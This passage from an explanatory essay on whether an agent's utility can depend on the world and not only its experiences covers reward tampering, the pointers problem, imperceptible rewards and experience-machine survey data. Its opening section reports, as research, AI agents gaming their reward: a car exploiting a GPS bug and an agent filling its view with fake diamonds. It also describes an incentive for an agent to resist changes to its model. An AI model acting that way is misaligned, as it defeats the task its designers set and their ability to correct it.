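The same trade-off between histories and inferred states appears in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes an agent that rewrites the function that computes its reward from one that corrupts the information the function receives. In one example of corrupted information, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

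A reward function relies on a relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in that relationship is normal, since an agent that turns its head sees different things without tampering. Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering as changing the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. The definition refers to features that matter for the task because one based on the full state of the world would miss obvious cases. If an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relationship between the input and the full state hasn't changed.

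In one example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds that the agent sees there. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the full history and give it only while the agent follows a policy known to complete the task. On this grid, that policy is to step up, step right and stop. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who already knew the policy would find it easier to program it directly.

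Their other remedy, from Hibbard, is to define the reward function over the agent's beliefs about the environment and use observations only to keep those beliefs accurate. Beliefs summarise the history and cannot contain more information than it does, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. Beliefs are more convenient because they are shorter and contain everything the agent uses to plan.

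The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the environment is in state 1 and not state 2. One predictive model might record this as (0.9, 0.1), while another that lists the states in the opposite order might record it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the environment was the same. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that designers can remove that incentive by having the agent plan as though it will always use its current model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's choices.

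The designer still needs to know which beliefs are about diamonds. Training an agent to predict its observations may not produce any such beliefs unless the observations sometimes reveal where the diamonds are.

### The pointers problem

Matching parts of a model to parts of the world is harder when the model belongs to a person. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the difficulty as a conflict between two claims that both seem true. First, people value the actual state of the world rather than their estimate of it, as when a mother wants her son to be safe. Second, the things people value, such as sons and safety, are high-level objects in their models of the world, and people valued them long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

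Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)]. The variables X describe things like trees, cars and other people. Most are latent, meaning that the person infers them from observations such as the light reaching their eyes. The person estimates the expectation using their own model, but u(X) depends on the variables' true values, which the person may never learn. For example, you may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life and never find out whether they did.

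To help this person, an AI with a different and better model of the world has to work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the person's latent variables, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because the variables feel to the person like pointers to real things. He names three ways a latent variable can cause trouble.

Something that people value and infer from their observations may not correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone can value the happiness of ghosts, and no fact about the world determines whether those ghosts are happy.

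People may also value things they have never estimated. Nobody can hold a complete model of the world in their head, since the head is a small part of the world. Wentworth suggests that people instead store something like a recipe and work out only the parts they need, as a programmer can define an infinite list and compute an entry only when it is needed. Similarly, if utility is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + … and your decision affects only X₃, you can compare your options by f(X₃) alone. You may value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever having thought about them. An AI that looked for your estimate of that stranger's happiness would not find one.

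Finally, the person's data may not determine the variable's value. A viewer can't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, however well they reason, and a smile and a rictus grin can look the same. In a later note on the essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would be unhappy if your name were left off, but if someone removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never know. Expected utility is still defined in such cases, because calculating it takes a probability for each outcome, and nobody has to find out which outcome happened.

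Together these leave the AI with a dilemma. If it adopts the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes about how the world works. If it uses its own model, the utility function may have no inputs. The equivalence result doesn't resolve this, because it assumes a single model, and here the person and the AI each have their own.

### Objections and replies

Some readers of the essay rejected its starting point. One argued that he wants his friends to be happy, not just look happy, because false appearances tend to be exposed, and it would hurt him to learn that a friend who had seemed content for a year was depressed throughout. This explanation works for friends, whose secrets come out, but not for the plaque. Anyone who would pay extra to ensure that the engraver does the work, knowing they would never find out either way, cares about something besides later disappointment.

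Another objection, from a later review of *The Pointers Problem*, is that people learn, so their starting point is better described as a prior over many possible models than as one fixed model that happens to be wrong. The reviewer sketches how a utility function could survive learning. The person has a sparse basic model that contains just enough to describe what matters, such as whether a friend is well or ill. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its own states to the states of the basic model. If r is the utility function on the basic model, a detailed state s has utility r(ι(s)). This has the same form as v(p(w)), the rule for giving utilities to finely described worlds. One hypothesis might explain illness by germs and another by an imbalance of humours, but each one's map would determine which of its states count as being well. The construction requires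 that the basic model never change and that every hypothesis worth considering fit it.

The reviewer also considers Demski's suggestion that the AI should adopt your prior along with your utility function. An AI that pursued your goals using beliefs you rejected could make plans you would have good reason to distrust. But if the AI shares your prior and you already act nearly as well as that prior allows, it is unclear how the AI could do better than you. The reviewer answers that the AI has other sources of information and other means of acting, including a computer that lets it consider hypotheses too complicated for you.

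The success of language models has prompted a different reply. They respond sensibly to requests about butter, health or happiness, so they seem to have learned what people mean by these words. That is good evidence that such concepts have counterparts in a model trained on human writing. But to use one of them as a goal, a designer has to identify the right internal variable, or find another way to make the system pursue that concept and not a close substitute. An alien might understand happiness perfectly and still not care about it. Readers have disagreed about which of these problems should be called the pointers problem. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, writes that people who discussed the essay with him often took different issues to be the main one.

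In *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025), Wentworth argues that most goals make sense only if some pattern holds in the environment. His example is sorting objects into two made-up kinds, bleggs and rubes, where the pattern is that the objects fall into two clusters. If they do, the task is fairly easy to specify: estimate which cluster each object belongs to, then sort accordingly. If there is only one cluster, any cutoff will be arbitrary and will probably tell you little about the objects' other properties.

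Health plausibly meets this condition. Fever, appetite, strength and blood pressure tend to change together when someone falls ill, so a doctor and a worried friend can recognize the same pattern even if their models are quite different. An AI can look for such patterns when it translates a person's variable into its own terms, but this does not help when the person values a distinction that no such pattern supports.

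A comment on *What Is the Alignment Problem?* objects to Wentworth's practice of describing agents by what they behave "as if" they were optimising, based on their inputs and outputs. The equivalence result partly supports this objection. Until you learn the truth about your neighbour's letters, your behaviour does not show whether you value your friend's health or assign fixed scores to histories, so no one can tell from it whether you will ask him to write.

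## Arguments that only experience can matter to an agent, and the replies

Some people hold that an agent can value only its own experience, so you cannot value a friend's health. They argue from facts that almost everyone accepts: decisions happen in the mind, getting what you want usually feels good, evidence arrives through the senses, and learning requires feedback.

### Decisions happen in the mind

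Your friend's health can affect what you do only by first affecting your mind. If two worlds differ in her health but leave your brain in exactly the same state, you will do the same thing in both. In the language of probability, the state of your mind M screens off the state of the world W from your decision D. Once you know M, learning W tells you nothing more about D:

P(D | M, W) = P(D | M)

*The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc, 2009) describes the argument that if only the state of your mind influences your decision, the utility function behind the decision must take states of mind as its input. On this view, when you choose between outcomes, you can compare only the experiences you expect to have. If someone claims that she would die to save others, a defender of the argument replies that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her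 life.

De Blanc answers that the argument confuses the mind doing the calculation with the future minds the calculation describes. When you consider sending the medicine, you imagine four possible futures, and you can score them in more than one way.

| Possible future | Probability | Score if you value cheerful letters | Score if you value her health |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is well and the letter is cheerful | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
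| She is well and the letter is gloomy | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| She is ill and the letter is cheerful | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| She is ill and the letter is gloomy | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 0.74 | 0.90 |

When you choose, all four descriptions and both calculations are in your head. Your mind screens off the world from your decision whichever column you use, so screening off is no reason to prefer either column.

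The argument would also rule out valuing even your own future experiences. If you could value only what was in your mind at the moment of choice, you couldn't value tomorrow's relief. You can only imagine that relief today, and it is no more present in your mind than your friend's health is.

De Blanc's reply leaves open what any particular agent values. One commenter on the post objects that an agent could care only about the number of paperclips in its field of vision and still have a coherent utility function. The reply rebuts an argument that every agent must care only about its own experience.

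Another commenter offers a case to show that most people care about more than their own experiences. Your best friend is dying, and you must choose between two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he will recover, but the pill will make him release a pheromone that leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow Pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumes that you would choose Pill A, even though Pill B gives you much better experiences.

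One reader worried that a hallucination you couldn't tell from your friend would be as conscious as he was, so Pill B would create a person as well as an experience. The reader later withdrew the objection. Removing the conversations and leaving only the false belief avoids the problem, and most people would probably still choose Pill A.

### Satisfaction as the only motive

Psychological hedonism is the view that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. A hedonist can accept that you would choose Pill A and still claim that you would choose it for the sake of how you feel. The usual argument is that people feel satisfied when they get what they want and know this in advance, so the expected satisfaction must be what they were after.

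Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in the 1720s, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. A hungry person enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because she has an appetite for food and not for stones. Her pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. Similarly, news of your friend's recovery is a relief because you wanted her to recover. If you had wanted only satisfaction, the news would not have satisfied you. In a note to the first sermon, Butler also distinguishes self-love, a person's general concern for their own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger and the desire for esteem.

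Butler's reply has two gaps. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, need no earlier desire, and people can come to want them for the pleasure alone. More seriously, a desire can come before a pleasure and still derive from a wish for pleasure. You might want your friend to be well only because you have learned that you are happier when she is. Butler shows that people want things other than satisfaction, but not that any of these desires is basic.

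The two pills test whether your desire is derived, because a derived desire should disappear along with the belief that supports it. You know when you choose that pill A breaks the connection between your friend's recovery and your later happiness. If you still want him to swallow it, your desire for his recovery cannot derive wholly from the happiness you expect afterwards.

A commenter on de Blanc's post offers what they call a mild defence of the opposing view. They argue that you say you would die for others because it pleases you now to think of yourself as that sort of person. You would go through with it because destroying that self-image would seem, at that moment, worse than dying. This argument avoids de Blanc's complaint that nobody can fit a lifetime's worth of satisfaction into a few moments.

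But it avoids the complaint by changing the theory. In the original version, you choose the option you expect to bring you the most pleasure. In the new one, you choose the option that is most pleasant to think about, and a pleasant thought need not be about your own pleasure. If you choose Pill A because the thought of your friend alive pleases you more than the thought of yourself deceived, you are using your present pleasure to rank the outcomes according to whether your friend lives.

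A hedonist could instead count the guilt you would feel before swallowing Pill B. But that guilt would last perhaps a minute, until the pill took effect, while Pill A brings decades of grief. Pill A would be less unpleasant overall only if the minute of guilt were worse than all the grief. Another commenter suggests that people irrationally treat other people's brains as their own and so count the pleasure of those they save. That may describe something real about sympathy, but a utility function that includes other people's pleasure is no longer defined over the agent's own experience.

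It is harder to know what people would really do. One commenter asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you would then forget it and never find out. The commenter expects people whose utility depends only on their perceptions to say yes and everyone else to say no. Others point out that people have reason to give the respectable answer, and one expects many of their own acquaintances would say yes for $100,000. Even an honest refusal might come from doubting that the person making the offer could make the consequences disappear.

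Psychological hedonism therefore remains a claim about what happens to motivate people. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, we can easily imagine a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Hedonists hold that no real soldier would do this unless she mistakenly believed that the choice would leave her better off. Schwarz agrees that people are often mistaken about their true motives, so the soldier's own account of hers would not settle the matter.

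Some hedonists respond that such a soldier would be irrational. Schwarz replies that decision theory uses a weaker notion of rationality, which requires only that an agent's choices make sense given her beliefs and desires. Even if we called the soldier irrational for neglecting her own good, the fault would lie in her goals, since she pursues them perfectly well. Defining utility as pleasure would misdescribe that fault as a failure to maximise expected utility. David Hume took the view furthest from the hedonist's, holding that it is not contrary to reason to choose your own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

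### All evidence comes through the senses

Another comment on de Blanc's post argues that an agent can compute a utility function only from the information it has. Apart from what it inherits, an agent learns about the world only through sense data, if awareness of its own internal state counts as sensing. Any utility function it can compute must therefore take sense data as input, and an agent that values the state of the world must first reconstruct that state from its perceptions. The commenter concludes that the utility functions over the world that an agent can calculate are a subset of the utility functions over perceptions.

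The commenter is right to the extent that, for an agent with a fixed model, a utility function over histories can reproduce any utility function over hidden states. But that function over histories combines what the agent values with what it believes.

Two people who want the same thing can have different functions of this kind. Suppose you and your friend's brother both give 1 to her being well and 0 to her being ill, and both start at even odds. You think letters are correct with probability 0.8, and he thinks 0.6. After a cheerful letter, your expected utility is 0.8 and his is 0.6. You disagree only about how reliable letters are, and you could settle that by checking how often past letters were right. If these functions from letters to numbers were your values, you and he would want different things, even though you both care only that she is well.

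The argument is about how an agent estimates value. An engineer might have only gauge readings from which to calculate the load on a bridge, but she wants to know the load because it could bring the bridge down. Although utility functions over the world are a subset of the functions over perceptions, they still measure the world. They are the ones whose scores the agent would revise if it learned that its perceptions had misled it.

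The argument does have a practical basis, since an agent can't use a utility function over states of the world if it has no way of estimating those states. For this reason, another comment predicts that the first reasonably intelligent machines will calculate utility from their own expected perceptions, as such machines are much easier to build.

### Differences nobody can observe

Under the access argument, you can value things you can only estimate. A stricter principle would rule out some of those too. On this view, if no observation could ever distinguish two situations, they don't really differ, and it makes no sense to prefer one to the other.

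Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, tests this principle on a photon sent towards the empty space between galaxy clusters. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect you. Yudkowsky argues that you should still believe the photon continues to exist.

His reason is that the version of Occam's razor AIXI uses penalizes a theory for the length of its program, but not for the size of the universe it describes. The laws that govern nearby photons also cover distant ones, so a theory on which photons vanish when they pass out of reach needs an additional law. If that law takes 20 bits to write, the theory starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable. No later observation can change this ratio, because both theories predict the same observations. Two theories can therefore have very different probabilities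 even if no test could distinguish them.

Yudkowsky calls the photon an implied invisible, because its existence follows from laws tested elsewhere. He contrasts it with an additional invisible, such as a Flying Spaghetti Monster that eats the photon once it is out of reach. No tested law implies the monster, and he advises leaving its probability where it was before you considered the evidence.

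The distinction matters for decisions. Suppose you could launch a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a faraway supercluster, where its passengers would found a colony. By the time they arrived, the universe would be expanding too fast for any message to get back. Would the launch be worth some effort, purely for the sake of the people who would live happily there? There is no point in sending the ship if it vanishes on the way, but if it continues, you can benefit people whose lives you will never observe. In the terms introduced earlier, the colonists' happiness is manipulable but not perceivable, like the effect of your anonymous gift.

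One reader replied that if he believed nothing existed beyond what he could affect or be affected by, he would expect the same experiences as everyone else, so he saw no point in arguing. Another claimed that existence is a relation between things, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once the two can no longer interact. Whether these replies apply to the ship depends on whose observations count. The colonists can observe their own lives, so a principle about differences that nobody could observe does not rule out caring about them. Only a principle about differences that you yourself could never observe would do so.

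That version has consequences few people would accept. A commenter imagines a box programmed to torture someone for 50 years and then destroy all the evidence. Once the box closes, nobody outside can observe or affect what happens in it. The commenter still gives the torture a strongly negative value, and so would most people.

Another question is how your thoughts can refer to a ship that no longer affects you. *The Fabric of Real Things* proposes that reference can follow causal links forwards as well as backwards. You saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and you know from other cases that objects keep existing when unobserved. Together, these facts pick out one particular ship.

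Neither essay proves that anyone should care about the colonists. Someone who cares only about their own experience can agree that the ship still exists and decline to pay for it. But that person needs another argument for the observation-grounded account, because "it makes no difference" is false if the colonists' lives count as a difference. The principle is more plausible for additional invisibles. If your utility depended on the mood of an undetectable monster, nothing you could find out would help you raise it.

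### Learning without feedback

A more technical argument comes from reinforcement learning. An agent that never observes its reward cannot tell which actions produced it, so it seems an agent can learn to pursue only what it observes.

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives an example in which the problem is insoluble. An agent has two actions, one leading to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can never find out because it sees the same thing whatever it does.

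Kosoy measures such failures by regret, the difference between the reward an agent can expect and the reward it would expect if it knew the true environment from the start. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, the starting state has a reward of 0.5, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights of all the steps add up to 10. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward is 0.5 at every step, for a total of 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that knew which action was good would get 0.5 at the start and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5.

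This calculation shows that valuing hidden states and valuing histories are not fully equivalent. If we replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, the ranking of policies stays the same, but the regret no longer measures what the agent loses by not knowing the hidden state. Every history now scores 0.5 per step, so the agent's expected total is still 5. The better-informed agent also scores 5, because the new reward function has the original uncertainty built into it, and the regret falls to zero.

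The example also shows where the argument from learning goes wrong. The agent's utility function is well defined, and the agent knows what it is, but it has no way to discover which action leads to the good state. This limits how well the agent can pursue its goal but doesn't change the goal.

Most things that people value without seeing are easier to investigate. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but somebody could measure it. Valuing something that no experiment could detect would be more like valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that had no effect on anything else.

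Kosoy therefore defines rewards over what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies, for every way the agent might act from now on, how probable each sequence of observations would be. Two situations count as the same instrumental state if no way of acting would give different probabilities. The reward function R must be continuous, and it must give a mixture of two states the average of their rewards:

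R(pμ + (1 − p)μ′) = p·R(μ) + (1 − p)·R(μ′)

Here μ and μ′ are instrumental states and p is a probability. The agent cannot distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states, so valuing the mixture differently would again make the reward depend on something unobservable.

Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that estimates the reward. The experiment is a way of acting that is certain to end, together with a score for each possible result. The average score equals the reward of the state the agent started in.

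The experiment may consume resources or be destructive. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal by pulling levers on the outside, and it hears sounds that hint at the results. It can also open a shutter and look in, but this makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. The machine can learn by looking occasionally, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips, so it almost never sees the outcome it values.

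Kosoy also proves that learning can succeed in a simplified setting, where the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in but doesn't know what they mean for its goal. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. If no mistake is irreversible and the experiments don't take too long on average, the agent's average regret approaches zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. Hidden rewards slow this down. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the main term in Kosoy's bound on regret shrinks with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when rewards are visible. With γ = 0.999999, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the term is 0.01 for hidden rewards and 0.001 for visible ones.

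Such problems belong to the wider theory of partial monitoring, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and receives a signal that may not reveal the resulting loss. For example, a shopkeeper learns whether a customer bought something at the posted price, but not how much the customer would have paid. When there are finitely many actions and outcomes, the best achievable total regret over T rounds is either zero or grows roughly like √T, T^(2/3) or T. If it grows like T, the player never improves, as in Kosoy's example with two actions. If it grows like T^(2/3), the player has to make some choices that incur losses in order to learn. The average regret per round then falls roughly like 1/T^(1/3), the same kind of rate as Kosoy's.

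Computer scientists have since studied hidden rewards as a practical problem. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that may have to ask a person to supervise them, or switch on a monitoring system, before they can see their rewards. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, treating an untested action as if it might be very good. This works when trying an action reveals its reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, point out that when some rewards are unobservable, an optimistic agent can settle on poor behaviour and never resolve its uncertainty. Suppose the agent in Kosoy's first example could see its rewards by accepting a penalty. If it were optimistic, it would keep taking whichever action might be good and have no reason to accept the penalty, so a designer has to make the agent seek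 information deliberately.

The hardest case for learning is an outcome that follows the agent's own death. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, every way of being destroyed leads to the same instrumental state and so has the same reward. The robot therefore could not prefer a death that saved its client to one that did not. Kosoy considers letting the robot model itself as a ghost that keeps observing the room but cannot act, and judges this too fragile to rely on. Another option is to allow many dead states with different rewards, but then there is no guarantee that the agent will learn to act well.

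Kosoy prefers to give the agent an outside adviser who already knows something about such outcomes. She speculates that people who die for their families or a greater good may similarly be following what others taught them about the value of a world without them.

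## Evidence on what people care about

The case of the two pills relied on a guess about which pill most people would choose. Philosophers and psychologists have since surveyed people about a similar choice. Economists have asked what people would pay to protect places they will never visit, and have studied why people turn down free information about their own lives.

### The experience machine

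Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know you were in a tank. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside.

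Nozick suggested that people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who had spent years in the experience machine was kind or brave. He then imagined a transformation machine, which would give you whatever character you wanted, and a result machine, which would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. These still disturbed him because they would live people's lives for them. His reasons for refusing to use the machines therefore concern the agent's actions and character as well as the state of the environment.

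Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. That theory is about what is good for you, which can differ from what you want. A smoker may want a cigarette that is bad for her, and a parent may want her child to do well even if she suffers greatly for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the fact that most people want contact with reality doesn't prove it is good for them. The better argument is that so many people want it, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. Nozick also separated what matters from what people want when he rewrote the case in 1989. He held that a connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters.

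To find out what a utility function takes as input, we need only the part about wanting. If you prefer a less pleasant life outside the machine for reasons other than how either life would feel, your utility function depends on something besides your experiences.

Ordinary judgements also seem to separate the two questions. In a series of studies reported in *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found that people give far more weight to someone's state of mind than to external conditions when deciding whether that person is happy, doing well or living a good life. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* describes experiments in which participants read about people who took part in socially approved wrongdoing against outsiders. Most participants were much less willing to say that someone of bad character had a good life, but no less willing to call that person happy or well off.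 So you could believe you would be better off in the machine and still refuse to enter, because being well off isn't all you want.

### Why people refuse

Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine for reasons other than valuing reality. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers 2014) tested this by surveying students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality.

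The students also explained their choices. Weijers classed about a third of the refusals as imaginative resistance, meaning that the student had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. He attributed another tenth to an overactive imagination, which adds frightening details to the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some students in this second group had only called the machine scary or unnatural, and its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

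Some answers that count as imaginative failures are good evidence about what people value. One of Weijers's students wrote of having responsibilities to others. When Guido Löhr put the case to professional philosophers in 2018, one said they could not ignore their husband and son. These answers break the rules of the thought experiment, which is only about what would be best for you. But someone who refuses for their son's sake seems to have a utility function that takes the son's life as input.

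Most philosophers also refuse. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents leaned towards not entering and 13% towards entering. In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked if entering would be rational. Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the case, and about as prone to imaginative failures, so their verdict deserves little extra weight.

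### Telling people they are already inside

The best-supported hedonist reply appeals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study of two groups of electricity customers, one with an expensive, reliable service and the other with a cheaper, less reliable one. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one labelled as their current service, and only 6% chose the other group's. People who refuse the machine may similarly be favouring their current life because it is the one they already have.

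Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the case. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they would unplug. He told a third of them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 3 of those 24 said they would unplug. He told another third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half said they would. The rest heard nothing about their real lives, and 54% said they would. In a further version, De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% said they would stay.

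De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible influence, since anyone who enters the experience machine gives up a familiar life for an unfamiliar one.

Defenders of hedonism like to cite the prison result, but even someone who cares a great deal about reality could prefer a simulated life to a real prison. The students who heard nothing about the outside provide a better test. If status quo bias alone explained their choices, nearly all of them should have stayed, but about half chose to leave. With only 24 people in the group, the true share who would leave could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The students who stayed are a problem for Nozick too, because they chose to keep friends they had just learned were simulated.

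Some of what looks like status quo bias may be loyalty to particular people. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have lost all their existing relationships by unplugging. Weijers investigated this in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) by surveying American adults online about a machine that would provide vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said accepting was the best thing to do for themselves. Among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of reach, 68% accepted.

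Someone who valued only experiences would have accepted either offer, because the machine was much more enjoyable in both. The difference of 26 percentage points suggests that many people who refuse do so to stay with the actual people they know. About a third still refused when those people were gone. Weijers also found that respondents who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, but he had tested many traits at once and warned that he hadn't yet corrected for this.

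### How much reality counts

Weijers wrote a case about a stranger called Boris to keep status quo bias from favoring either option. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between the machine and reality for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. The survey asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. Of 77 students, about 55% said he should choose the machine.

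This is about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's original case. In his 2018 slides, Weijers attributes 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. By his figures, status quo bias in the strict sense accounts for less than a third of the change. Choosing for a stranger might reduce other biases, but it also removes the reader's own attachments, which are part of what we want to learn about.

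In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that people who favour the machine for Boris may still value reality, but value the extra pleasure more. He therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life.

The survey did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. Rowland replies that indifferent people should have divided about evenly between the two answers, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more lasting limitation is that even a tiny preference for reality would decide between otherwise equal options, so the survey shows that reality matters in most people's judgements but not how much.

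We can combine these results in a simple model. Let d be the value a person places on the extra enjoyment the machine offers, b the value she places on contact with reality, and s her reluctance to leave the life she is used to. Someone living in reality enters the machine if d > b + s. Someone already inside leaves if b > d + s. For Boris, who is equally used to both, the machine is better if d > b.

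| The choice | Is the machine more enjoyable? | The familiar life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine (original case) | Yes | Reality | 84% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | Yes | Both | 45% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | No | Both | 90% |
| Leave for an unknown life | Not stated | Machine | 54% |
| Leave for a prison | Yes | Machine | 13% |

The results fit better if most people give some weight to both pleasure and reality. If b were zero for everyone, respondents should have split evenly over Boris when the pleasure was equal, and all of them should have chosen the machine for him when the machine was more enjoyable. If people cared only about reality, removing the machine's advantage should not have doubled the share who chose reality for Boris.

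They might also come from a mixture of people who care only about experience and people who care only about reality. Suppose the 45% who chose reality for Boris despite the extra pleasure all cared only about reality. With equal pleasure, they would choose reality again and the rest, who care only about experience, would split evenly, for a total of about 73%, whereas Rowland found 90%. The comparison is rough because the samples and wording differed, but it favours the explanation that individuals care about both.

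People's answers also depend on the device. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The pill is more familiar, so people may distrust it less. It also lets them keep living among real people and perceiving the world around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's circumstances. In the model, the pill makes b smaller because it takes away less contact with reality. We would expect higher acceptance of the pill both from people who value such contact and from people who are wary of machines.

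### Paying for things never seen

Nobody has faced a real choice about entering an experience machine, but people do give money to protect distant places and animals. Economists have tried to measure how much people value these places and animals.

John Krutilla, an American economist, argued for counting such values in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). He noted that many people get satisfaction from knowing that wilderness remains in North America, even though they would be appalled at the prospect of being exposed to it. Economists use the term "existence value" for the value a thing has to people who will never use it. Krutilla's example doesn't show whether these people want the wilderness to exist or want the satisfaction of believing that it does.

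The existence of a wilderness has no market price, so economists estimate its value by contingent valuation, a survey that describes a hypothetical programme and asks whether people would pay for it. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off the coast of Alaska. The state then commissioned the best-known example of the method, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values Resulting from the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1992), from Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues.

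Interviewers visited a national sample of households and completed 1,043 interviews. They described the damage and then a plan to have ships escort tankers through the area, which would prevent a second spill of that kind over the next ten years. Each respondent then said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-off tax, set at $10, $30, $60 or $120 depending on the respondent. Interviewers next asked anyone who said yes to $30 about $60, and anyone who said no to $30 about $10. The two answers place the most a person would pay within a range, and the ranges together show how support falls as the price rises.

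About two-thirds of respondents agreed to pay $10, and about a third agreed to pay $120. Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $31. Multiplying this by roughly 90 million households gave $2.8 billion, mostly from people who had never been to the affected coast.

These payments were hypothetical. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) reviewed 29 experiments that compared hypothetical with real payments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. Dividing $31 by three leaves about $10 per household, which is still a substantial value for a coast most of these households will never see. It is harder to determine what they would be paying for.

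### Buying a good feeling

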